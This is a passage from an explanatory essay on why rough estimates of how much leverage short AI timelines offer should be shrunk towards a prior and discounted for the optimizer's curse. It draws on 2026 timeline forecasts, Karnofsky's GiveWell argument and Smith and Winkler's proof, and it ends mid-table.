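# Bayesian adjustment, the optimizer's curse and the choice of which AI timelines to plan for

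## Leverage, timelines and the estimates behind them

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach some stated level of ability, such as being able to do AI research without human help. People who work on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, need these forecasts to plan their work. A programme that trains undergraduates is of little use if the decisive events come next year, and an emergency plan built around today's companies may be useless in 2045. Since nobody knows the date, planners have to choose which dates to prepare for. Many people in the field advise preparing for the date on which your work would matter most, which they usually take to be an early one, rather than for the most probable date.

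That advice depends on quantities that nobody has measured and a few people have roughly guessed. Statisticians and charity evaluators have long known that such guesses go wrong in predictable ways, and their results apply directly to the choice of which timelines to plan for.

### Probability times leverage

A *timeline world* is a scenario in which a stated AI milestone arrives by a stated date. Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares three such worlds in its research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). In these worlds, AI systems take over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American companies very probably reaches the milestone, most governments and industries have barely adopted AI, and no binding international agreement covers it. In the 2035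 world, institutions have had most of a decade to get used to AI at roughly the current level, and there is a substantial chance that China leads. In the 2045 world, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead.

The *leverage* of a timeline world is how much good a given effort does if that world turns out to be the actual one. The definition leaves probability out on purpose. A planner brings the two together only at the end, by multiplying them. Suppose a team gives a short world a probability of 20% and a long one 80%, and thinks a year of its work would do 10 units of good in the first and 2 in the second (all four figures are invented):

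- Short world: 0.2 × 10 = 2.0
- Long world: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6

The team should plan for the short world, even though it thinks that world is only a quarter as likely as the other. The decision depends on the *leverage multiplier*, which is the leverage of one world divided by that of a reference world, here 10 / 2 = 5. The short world is the better choice only if the multiplier exceeds 4, the ratio of the two probabilities. If the true multiplier were 3, the team should plan for the other world.

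This is a simplification, since most work does some good in more than one world. Oscar Delaney acknowledges in *What timelines to act on* that, strictly, a planner should estimate what each plan would achieve in every world and weight the results by probability. Forethought splits leverage according to what the work is for. If the aim is to prevent AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, leverage is the reduction in that risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Averting a takeover is therefore worth less in a world where a handful of people then end up owning nearly everything. If the aim is to improve the future without a takeover, leverage is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

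### Why short timelines might carry more leverage

Defenders of planning for short timelines usually begin by arguing that the work is neglected. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, only people who are already at work, or nearly so, will have had a chance to contribute, so each of them makes up a larger share of the total effort. Delaney adds that most of the world does not take seriously an imminent *intelligence explosion* (rapid improvement once AI systems do the research that improves AI systems), which gives outsized influence to those who do.

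Short-timeline worlds are also easier to plan for, because less will have changed. Someone preparing for 2027 knows roughly which companies matter, how they train their models and who holds political office. A long-timeline world may come after a slump in AI investment and a switch to a quite different technical approach. Some defenders also argue that people think more concretely about next year than about the 2040s and fool themselves less.

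Defenders of planning for short timelines also argue that short worlds are more dangerous and that effort does more good where there is more danger to remove. Forethought accepts that short worlds are more dangerous, because the most workable safeguards use weaker, trusted models to monitor and constrain stronger ones, and these safeguards will work less well if capabilities jump. The second claim is less certain. Effort probably changes a risk most when the outcome is in real doubt, and hardly at all when disaster is almost certain or almost impossible. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall will therefore find much of the danger in unusually short worlds and want to work on those, while someone who thinks it very likely may decide that catastrophe can still be avoided only in long worlds. Delaney lists both inferences, one on each side of the question. Which one applies depends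 on the probability of catastrophe, about which researchers disagree enormously.

The last main reason to plan for short timelines is that their deadlines come first. A planner who prepares for 2027 and turns out to be wrong can switch to slower plans in 2028, but one who prepares for 2040 cannot go back and prepare for an earlier date. Defenders also expect work aimed at short timelines to remain useful under long ones more often than the reverse. Sceptics answer that urgency can do harm, since AI companies can cite short timelines as a reason to push the frontier forward themselves.

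On the other side, Forethought points mainly to growth, better understanding and work that takes years. Money compounds, and researchers train other researchers. The effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by between two and six from 2027 to 2035. Ideas would also improve in that time, as researchers have analysed some of the plausible threats, such as coups carried out with AI, in depth only in the last few years. Outreach to school pupils and backing candidates for junior political office both take a decade to pay off, and certain international agreements need many steps in sequence. Many people in the field are also young and will have more influence later. However, if governments and other funders also start to take the risk seriously by 2035, the field will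 be more crowded, and an extra researcher or an extra million dollars will achieve less.

Neither Forethought nor Delaney thinks these reasons settle the matter for everybody. Delaney finds the case for short timelines a bit stronger and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's own forecast, a date somewhat earlier than the median. Forethought recommends that experienced people who can start direct work now focus on worlds with short timelines, that funders focus on worlds nearer 2035, and that people who want to improve the future rather than prevent takeover focus on still longer timelines. That seems right, and it follows from defining leverage for a particular effort in a particular world. Two people can share a forecast and still reasonably plan for different dates. But these are mostly judgments about which timelines offer more leverage, and the arithmetic above requires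 an estimate of how much more. Forethought offers some rough figures for one component, but the lists of reasons do not provide that estimate.

### Where the forecasts stand

The other factor, probability, changed a lot during 2026. Forecasts need to be compared with care because they use different milestones. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes six countdowns that people conflate, including the time until an AI system has a particular ability and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Nearly all published forecasts concern the first of these, although the second is the deadline that matters for planning.

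In April, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from his earlier estimate of around 15% (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*). In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of much the same milestone above 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026).

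A large panel surveyed that spring was far more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert thought this 80% likely to happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, said 2047. Part of the gap comes from the definition. The system has to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and an AI that automates AI research might still fall short of that. The definition doesn't explain the whole gap, because the panel also seems to have underestimated near-term progress.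 It guessed that by the end of 2026 the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability would be those that take a human expert three to four hours, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had closed. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic.

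The sharpest shift came in November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI) summarises METR's central finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can inspect only some of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

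Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its forecasts, mainly because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. This means roughly that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance before 2029. His version of their model had also implied a less than 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now think it is.

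The group's August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), explains that these forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November figures likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anyone who thinks a pause or strict regulation is likely should use a lower number for 2027 in the multiplication above.

Others moved less. Mowshowitz puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people are overreacting. In an August interview with Robert Wiblin, before METR's report, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI capable of taking over the world, though he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He had already argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that because experts continue to disagree, most people should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates instead of favouring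 one. He notes there that the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years.

One can accept all of Ord's point and still plan for 2027, because a wide spread leaves some probability on short worlds, and greater leverage in those worlds may be enough to justify the choice. How much greater it must be depends on the forecast. If there are only two possible worlds, a short one with probability p and a long one, they tie when leverage in the short world is (1 − p)/p times leverage in the long one. That ratio is 9 when p is 10% and about 2.5 at Greenblatt's April figure. Above 50% it falls below 1, so the short world wins without any extra leverage. The leverage argument therefore matters least to people who are already confident of short timelines and most to those with broad or long timelines, whose choice depends on how much more leverage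 they think the short world offers.

### What a rough estimate is

Suppose an analyst concludes that the short world has five times the leverage of the long one. That figure is the *estimate*, V. The actual multiplier is the *true value*, μ, and the difference between the two is the *error*. Unlike the error in most estimates, this one will be nearly impossible to measure even afterwards, because only one timeline will happen and nobody will see what the same work would have done in another.

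An estimate is *unbiased* if the errors of many estimates made in the same way would average out to zero. An unbiased estimate can still be far off, just as an archer whose arrows scatter evenly around the target may never hit it. The *standard deviation* of the errors measures how widely they scatter, and this report calls it the estimate's *error spread*, σ. When errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two thirds of them are smaller than one standard deviation and about 95% are smaller than two. The error spread can be large for questions like these. Forethought says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have changed which timeline world came out with the most valuable future.

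Before seeing the figure of five, a planner already has some idea of which multipliers are plausible, and would find ten thousand far more surprising than two. The *prior* expresses that idea as a distribution of possible true values with a mean m and a standard deviation, or spread, τ. The *posterior* is the planner's distribution after taking the estimate into account. Bayes's rule calculates it by multiplying the prior probability of each possible true value by the probability of getting this estimate if that value were correct, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. When the prior and the errors both follow normal curves, the mean of the posterior is a weighted average of m and the estimate V.

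Multipliers need to be converted to logarithms first. An analyst who is unsure of the figure of five usually means that it could be off by some factor, say two, in either direction. The resulting values, 2.5 and 10, are equally far from 5 on a logarithmic scale but not on an ordinary one. A normal curve around 5 on the ordinary scale would also allow negative multipliers, which are impossible. And analysts tend to build such figures by multiplying several guesses together, so the errors multiply too. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, and sums of many independent errors tend towards the normal curve. On the logarithmic scale, a multiplier of 1, meaning no difference between the worlds, sits at zero. An error spread of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) means that about two thirds of estimates fall within a factor of two of the truth.

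An estimate that is unbiased in logarithms can be biased in ordinary units. If an estimate is equally likely to be double or half the true value, its errors average zero in logarithms, but the estimate itself averages 1.25 times the true value. Expected good is measured in ordinary units, so when someone calls an estimate unbiased, it matters which scale they mean.

Planners usually see a leverage estimate because someone compared several worlds, or several ways of spending a year's work, and recommended the one with the highest estimate. They therefore need to know how far to trust a rough leverage estimate, and how that changes when the estimate was picked for being the highest.

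## Why a rough estimate should be pulled towards a prior

Charity evaluators faced the problem of rough estimates years before anyone compared timeline worlds. A donor who wants to do the most good has to choose between vaccines, lobbying and disaster prevention with little good data, but can estimate the value of each by multiplying a few guesses together. Holden Karnofsky argued against taking such estimates at face value in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a post on the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded.

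### The reasoning Karnofsky rejected

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Karnofsky accepted this idea but objected to a habit he called *explicit expected-value* decision-making. Someone with this habit writes a formula for the good that a dollar does in some programme, fills it with figures that are largely guesses, and arrives at a value V. They admit that V is extremely rough but see no reason to think it too high rather than too low, so they treat it as the programme's expected value and rank it against the figures for other programmes. If they doubt the charity running the programme, they apply a discount, so that if it wastes three quarters of its money, a dollar still achieves a quarter of V. One of Karnofsky's examples was a website, the *Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy*, whose calculations implied that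 paying for political advocacy for foreign aid was between 8 and 22 times as good as giving to VillageReach, a health charity. An argument that short-timeline work should take priority because it has five times the leverage of long-timeline work takes the same form.

Karnofsky thought that ranking options by their estimates alone defied common sense, even without any mathematics. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you guess wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If you rank by estimates alone, you let the child drown. Charities whose donors all ranked this way would also have a strong incentive to announce ambitious programmes and withhold anything that might lower the estimate. He wrote that he trusted these intuitions more than the formal argument he built on them.

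Before seeing an estimate, a donor has some evidence about how much good such actions usually do, if only from the results of their own past actions. Bayes's rule combines that evidence with the estimate, and under ordinary assumptions the result lies between the estimate and the prior mean. The rougher the estimate, the closer the result is to the prior mean. Two programmes with the same V can therefore have different expected values, and a ranking that doesn't account for how rough each estimate is will sometimes put the wrong one on top. These steps are hard to reject, and most of the later disagreement is about how wide the prior and the errors are.

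### Restaurants and beers

Most people already reason this way about reviews. Karnofsky compared a new restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars to an older one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Nearly everyone would expect a better meal at the older restaurant, although its average rating is lower.

BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers by users' reviews, had turned this intuition into a formula. If a beer has n reviews with an average of R, and the average across the whole list is C, its score is

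score = n/(n + k) × R + k/(n + k) × C

In 2011 the site set k at 10 and C was 3.66, so in effect each beer started with ten imaginary reviews of 3.66. A beer with one five-star review scored 3.78, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scored 4.88. With the same settings, the new restaurant scores 3.97 and the old one 4.70.

Karnofsky liked the formula but noted that the site gave no reason for choosing 10, and he couldn't see what a reason would look like. A reader of GiveWell's cross-post of the essay on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, correctly suggested that the number should depend on how much reviews vary. Averaging n independent reviews divides the error variance by n. If the true quality of beers varies with spread τ, and single reviews scatter around a beer's true quality with spread s, the correct k is s²/τ². Setting k at 10 therefore means assuming that reviews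 of the same beer differ about three times as much as beers do. BeerAdvocate could have checked this against its own data. Nobody can run the same check on timeline leverage, because there is no list of past timeline worlds with known results.

### What "unbiased" does and doesn't guarantee

The words "even when they're unbiased" in Karnofsky's title puzzle many readers, who see no reason to move an estimate in one direction if it is as likely to be too high as too low.

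In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord gave the example of an IQ test. People's true scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and someone scores 150. Suppose the test is unbiased and its errors have a standard deviation of 5 points (a figure added here for illustration). The person's true score could be 145 if they had a good day, or 155 if they had a bad one. These errors are equally likely, but about nine times as many people have a true score of 145 as have one of 155. The best guess is therefore below 150, and is 145 by the formula derived below.

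The estimate is unbiased in one sense and biased in another, and van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, set the two side by side. With a normal prior centred on zero:

- Hold the true value fixed and repeat the estimate many times. The raw estimates average out to the true value, and the shrunken ones come out too close to zero.
- Hold the estimate fixed and consider all the true values that might have produced it. The shrunken estimate is right on average, and the raw one is too far from zero.

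An estimate is unbiased if repeated estimates of the same true value would average out to that value. A planner, however, always has a single estimate and doesn't know the true value. Medical statisticians face the same problem with clinical trials. Randomisation gives far better grounds for calling a trial's estimate unbiased than anyone has for a leverage multiplier, yet *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) still recommends shrinking trial results.

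### The formula

For the general case, Karnofsky turned to Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, who worked out the mathematics for the post. Suppose the prior (mean m, spread τ) and the error in the estimate V (mean zero, spread σ) are both normal. Bayes's rule then gives each possible true value μ a posterior probability proportional to

exp( −½ [ (μ − m)²/τ² + (V − μ)²/σ² ] )

The first term in the square brackets grows as μ moves away from the prior mean, and the second grows as μ moves away from the estimate. Together they are quadratic in μ, which makes the posterior a normal curve too. Its peak, which is also its mean, lies where the bracket is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

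(μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ²

and solving for μ gives

posterior mean = wV + (1 − w)m, with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The posterior variance is one divided by the coefficient of μ² in the bracket, 1/τ² + 1/σ²:

posterior variance = τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²)

The weight on the estimate, w, depends only on the ratio of σ to τ, and it falls quickly as that ratio rises because both are squared. The adjusted estimate keeps half of the original's distance from the prior mean when σ equals τ, but only a tenth when σ is three times τ.

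Karnofsky illustrated this with charts in which the prior has mean 0 and spread 1, the estimate is 10, and only the error spread changes. For four error spreads the formula gives:

| Error spread (σ) | Weight on the estimate (w) | Posterior mean | Posterior spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 8 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.01 | about 0.1 | 1.00 |

The estimate is 10 in every row, so a donor who knows only that figure can't tell whether the option is worth 8 or is barely different from the average. In the last row, the error is as large as the estimate, and the donor's belief hardly changes.

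In a follow-up that November, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky explained that the mean of 0 stands for the good done by a gift to an average charity, not for no good at all, and that 1 stands for a charity one standard deviation better, roughly the top 16%. An estimate of 10 is therefore an extraordinary claim. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected on LessWrong that the prior and the evidence in the charts could not both be correct, because they barely overlap. He argued that someone who sees them so far apart should admit confusion instead of multiplying them together.

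This objection is fair for the top half of the table. If the prior and an error spread of 1 were both right, an estimate of 10 would be seven standard deviations from the expected value, so it would be sensible to suspect that one of them is wrong. But in the bottom row, the estimate is only about one standard deviation from what the model predicts, because very rough methods can be expected to produce extreme figures. Karnofsky's argument is about rough estimates, so the objection doesn't refute it.

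Additional independent evidence reduces the shrinkage. If K independent estimates, each with error spread σ, all give the same figure, their average has an error spread of σ/√K. Nine independent estimates of 10 with an error spread of 3 therefore deserve as much weight as one with an error spread of 1, and they raise the posterior mean to 5, compared with 1 for a single estimate with an error spread of 3. Karnofsky warned that formal estimates of the same thing are rarely independent, because analysts use the same background data and make the same simplifications. He preferred to look at a charity from unrelated angles. Arguments for short timelines circulate within a small community whose members read one another's work, so five analysts who agree on a multiplier may provide little more evidence than one would.

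### Multipliers

Karnofsky kept to ordinary numbers for simplicity and said the analysis carries over to logarithms. For leverage multipliers that is the natural scale. Write M for the prior's median. The weighted average of logarithms turns into a product of powers:

posterior median = V^w × M^(1 − w)

Suppose a planner's prior is centred on a multiplier of 1, which favours neither world, and is uncertain by a factor of 3. Then τ is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, and about two thirds of the probability lies between one third and 3. An analyst then estimates that the short world has 10 times the leverage of the long one, give or take a factor of 5, so σ is about 1.61. The weight on the estimate is 1.21/(1.21 + 2.59), or about 0.32, and the posterior median is 10 to the power 0.32, about 2.1.

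That is a large change from assumptions that are not especially harsh. With a 20% probability on the short world, the multiplier has to exceed 4. The raw estimate clears that bar easily and the corrected one does not. If the analyst's figure were better or worse grounded, the same prior would give these results:

| Estimate of 10, uncertain by a factor of | Weight on the estimate (w) | Posterior median | Posterior mean |
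|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The mean is higher than the median in every row because the posterior is symmetrical in logarithms but skewed upwards in ordinary units. In the third row, the posterior is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5. Multiplying the median of 2.1 by that factor gives about 5.2, a gain of 3.1, while dividing by it gives about 0.8, a loss of only 1.2. The high values therefore raise the mean by more than the low values lower it. If s is the posterior spread in logarithms, the mean is the median times exp(s²/2), which in this row is about 1.5 times the median.

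A planner should ordinarily compare the mean with the threshold, because expected good is an average, but the mean of a ratio can mislead. The prior in this example has a median of 1 but a mean of about 1.8. If the multiplier instead measures the long world against the short one, the mean is again about 1.8, yet the two worlds cannot each have nearly twice the other's expected leverage. The decision depends on the expected leverage of the short world divided by the expected leverage of the long one. If the planner knows the long world's leverage and doubts only the short world's, that ratio is the mean multiplier. If the planner is equally unsure of both on the logarithmic scale, it is the median. At Ryan Greenblatt's April forecast the threshold was about 2.5, which falls between the median and the mean in the third row. A planner with that forecast would have to work out how much of the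 uncertainty is about each world's leverage before choosing. Karnofsky (2014) later used medians for a different reason. The distributions he combined in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* were so heavy-tailed that their means came out unrealistically high.

The meaning of "unbiased" also makes a difference on this scale. Guy Srinivasan, a reader, pointed out that Amodei's write-up gave the log-normal error a mean of 1 and its logarithm a mean of 0, which can't both be true. The reply was that Amodei presumably meant a median of 1, so that an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and the figures above follow that reading. If the analyst's estimates were instead correct on average in ordinary units, an error factor of 5 would imply that most of them were too low. The posterior median in the example would then be 3.1 instead of 2.1, which would put it above a planner's threshold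 of 2.5. Srinivasan reran the calculation under this second reading and still found that very uncertain estimates hardly ever lead to large posterior values.

A planner's prior has to be very weak before they can take a rough estimate more or less literally. Some people say that theirs is, but Karnofsky thought this threw away information that everybody has. To give a weight of 0.9 to an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of 5, a planner would need a prior that is uncertain by a factor of 125. Such a prior implies, before the planner has heard any argument, about a one in six chance that the short world has more than 125 times the leverage of the long one, and few people who compare timeline worlds believe anything like that.

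### Why a flat discount is a different correction

Many people who suspect that an estimate is too optimistic cut it by a round proportion and feel they have been cautious. Karnofsky's main example was an argument for the charity Deworm the World by Will Crouch, the philosopher now called William MacAskill. One well-known source estimated that deworming cost $3.40 per disability-adjusted life-year, equivalent to one year of healthy life. The charity spent about 74% of its money on deworming. Crouch assumed, "very implausibly", that it wasted the rest, so he divided $3.40 by 0.74 and got $4.60, which was still excellent.

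The discount allows for waste but not for the possibility that the $3.40 figure was wrong, which was the larger uncertainty. A few months later, GiveWell reported major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such figures.

Bigger discounts don't repair this, because a flat discount takes no account of how rough the estimate is, how firm the prior is, or how far apart the two are. The following figures use the same prior as before and estimates uncertain by a factor of 5:

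| Estimated multiplier | After a 90% discount | Posterior median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.0 |

The discount is too harsh for the estimate of 10 and far too lenient for the estimate of 1,000, which the formula cuts by 99%. It also lowers the estimate of 0.1, which the correction should raise nearly fivefold, because an unusually low estimate is as suspect as an unusually high one.

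Shrinkage can also change how options rank, which a flat discount applied to all of them cannot do. With the same prior, an estimate of 10 that is uncertain by a factor of 10 falls to about 1.5, while an estimate of 4 that is uncertain by a factor of 2 falls only to about 2.7. Karnofsky's most extreme case was *Pascal's mugging*, a puzzle in which a stranger threatens harm so vast that even a 99.99% discount leaves an enormous expected loss.

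A planner can still allow for waste or failure in an estimate. If there is evidence that a quarter of a programme's effort will be lost, the estimate should include that loss, but the planner still has to shrink the result towards the prior.

### Whether the argument is against expected value

Ord, who had helped to found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, commented the day after the post appeared. He agreed that donors should move estimates towards a prior, and by more when the evidence is weaker, and said that his organisation had been doing so informally since before its launch. But he thought Karnofsky had treated two questions as one: whether to choose the option with the highest expected value, and how to calculate expected values. He wrote that choosing the highest is not very controversial, provided donors have calculated correctly. He thought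 Karnofsky's real objection was to the use of unadjusted figures, and he agreed with it.

Karnofsky doubted that they agreed as much as this suggested. Giving What We Can described some charities as about 100 times as effective as typical health programmes in poor countries, and its tiers of recommended charities appeared to follow the order of the published cost estimates exactly. He knew of no analysis in which the organisation examined how large the errors in those estimates might be. He also quoted Crouch's remark that symmetrical uncertainty counts against a programme only for a risk-averse donor. The remark is mistaken. Even a risk-neutral donor should mark down a high estimate with symmetrical errors, because the errors make a lower true value more likely.

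Ord answered that his organisation quoted raw numbers because it had no others, and that adjusted numbers would contain a large subjective element, which readers tend to dislike. He said Crouch had only been setting a lower limit, since a charity that spends 70% of its money on work known to be highly effective must be at least 0.7 times as effective as that work. This supports the step from $3.40 to $4.60, but not the $3.40 itself. Publishing raw figures and letting readers apply their own priors has some merit, but ranking charities by those figures is harder to defend.

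Karnofsky said he had never disagreed with the theoretical point. In a comment under GiveWell's cross-post, he wrote that he aimed to maximise expected good and considered himself risk-neutral in his giving. He firmly rejected estimates without a Bayesian adjustment. He was also sceptical of explicit estimates in general, though less firmly, and was open to a formal adjustment if someone did it well enough. He had examined many cost-effectiveness estimates, including those of the Copenhagen Consensus and the Poverty Action Lab, and had never seen one with such an adjustment. Amodei thought the disagreement went deeper than Ord acknowledged, because explicit calculation may be a poor tool even for people who want to maximise expected good.

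Ord's distinction matters for timelines because it means that shrinking an estimate towards a prior is no reason to prefer safe bets. A planner who accepts the correction can still plan entirely for a scenario with a 20% chance of happening. Karnofsky later complained that readers thought he opposed speculative long shots, when he had always regarded GiveWell itself as one.

Karnofsky kept one preference that is harder to reconcile with Ord's account. He compared a fair coin that pays $100 on heads with an investment that pays $100 if an obscure business goes public, which the investor gives a 60% chance and then lowers to 50% to be conservative. At those odds, both have an expected value of $50. Karnofsky thought the investment deserved less weight even if the 50% was an attempt to include a Bayesian adjustment, because the investor will have other relevant evidence, such as a poor record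 of picking investments. If the 50% leaves that evidence out, he is right, and the investor should lower it further. But if it already reflects all the investor's evidence, the two bets are worth the same to anyone who is risk-neutral, and lowering it again is a mistake. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* later applied this reasoning to GiveWell's own models, arguing that an outside adjustment would over-correct because most inputs already reflected the researchers' posterior beliefs.

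## Why the option with the highest estimate is usually overestimated

The shrinkage formula adjusts one estimate at a time, but most estimates that reach a planner have already been picked out as the highest of those compared. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) proved that the option with the highest unadjusted estimate is, on average, worth less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

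Smith and Winkler consider business decisions in which analysts recommend an investment to an executive, who sees nothing unfair in their work but still feels sceptical. Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as the value that an analysis with unlimited time and money would give, which a $50,000 study can only approximate. *Disappointment* is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, and *expected disappointment* is the average of that difference over many decisions. This average is never negative, so the executive has good reason to be sceptical.

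### The proof

Call the option with the highest estimate "chosen" and the option with the highest true value "best". They may or may not be the same option, and the planner can't tell. The best option is worth at least as much as the chosen one, and the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best one's. Therefore

V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The left-hand side is the disappointment. The right-hand side is the error in the estimate of one particular option, which depends only on the true values and not on the estimates. That option's estimate is unbiased, so its error averages zero, and expected disappointment therefore can't be negative. Yakov Ben-Haim (2019) sets out the proof in this form in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

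The proof assumes only that the estimates are unbiased. Their errors need not be normally distributed or independent, and some estimates can be rougher than others. Expected disappointment is zero only if the best option is certain to have the highest estimate or tie for it, which is rarely true of the options people compare in practice.

### Three equal options

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero. The errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because the true values are equal, the option with the highest estimate is the one with the largest error. All three errors are negative only one time in eight, so the planner overestimates the chosen option seven times in eight.

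To find the average of the highest estimate, let F(v) be the chance that a single estimate falls below v. The highest of three falls below v only if all three do, which has probability F(v)³. The mean of that distribution is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. Since the true value is zero, the expected disappointment is also about 0.85. If the errors had standard deviation σ, it would be about 0.85σ.

It rises with the number of options, though more and more slowly:

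| Number of equal options | Expected disappointment, in error spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |

The last row comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, as cited in lukeprog's LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The count of options should include those the analyst estimated and then dropped from the write-up.

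The effect is large for estimates of leverage. If two timeline worlds have equal leverage, and an analyst's estimate of each is independently uncertain by a factor of 3, the geometric average of the ratio between the higher and lower estimates will be about 3.5. With three such worlds, the average ratio between the highest and lowest will be more than 6. Estimation errors alone could therefore easily produce a multiplier above 4, the threshold for a planner who gives the short world a 20% chance.

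### When the true values differ

Disappointment is greatest when the options' true values are equal. It is smaller when one option is much better than the rest, because that option will usually have the highest estimate, and its own estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but the disappointment figures they published in 2006 were wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures, though the old ones still circulate, for instance in Ben-Haim's notes.

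| Gap between neighbouring true values, in error spreads | Disappointment as published | Disappointment, corrected | Best option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

A gap of one error spread removes about a third of the disappointment, rather than the roughly three quarters given in the old figures.

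The correction attributes the error to the simulation model but gives no details. The old figures match the chosen option's estimate minus the true value of the *best* option. With a gap of 1, the true values are −1, 0 and 1, and the winning estimate averages about 1.22, which is 0.22 above the best option's value. But the planner picks a worse option 27% of the time, so the chosen option's true value averages only about 0.68, and the average disappointment is 0.54.

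The remaining 0.32 is *regret*, the value lost by not choosing the best option. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how firms should read experiments that compare several treatments, separate these quantities in general:

estimate of chosen − value of chosen = (estimate of chosen − value of best) + regret

The distinction matters because a correction can repair the estimate and leave the regret as large as before.

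### The size of the errors

A planner doesn't know the gaps between true values, but may have a prior for them. If the true values come from a normal prior with spread τ and the estimates have independent errors with spread σ, the expected disappointment follows from the shrinkage formula. The estimates themselves have a spread of √(τ² + σ²). Write κ for the figure in the table of equal options, such as 0.85 for three. The highest estimate is then on average κ√(τ² + σ²) above the prior mean. A share w of that distance is real and the rest is error, so

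expected disappointment = (1 − w) × κ × √(τ² + σ²) = κσ²/√(τ² + σ²)

For three options and a prior spread of 1, this gives a disappointment of 0.19 when the error spread σ is 0.5, 0.60 when σ is 1 and 1.51 when σ is 2. Doubling σ always more than doubles the disappointment, because the errors are larger and also more likely to determine which option has the highest estimate.

The formula appears in Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, who could test it because they were able to measure something close to the true values. They had language models write four new versions of their own instructions, score each on a small set of questions, and adopt the best one if it beat the current instructions. They then measured the real gain on 600 other questions. For 72 adoptions in the first round, with the prior taken from a separate pilot, the results were:

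| Questions used to choose | Average overstatement of the gain | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
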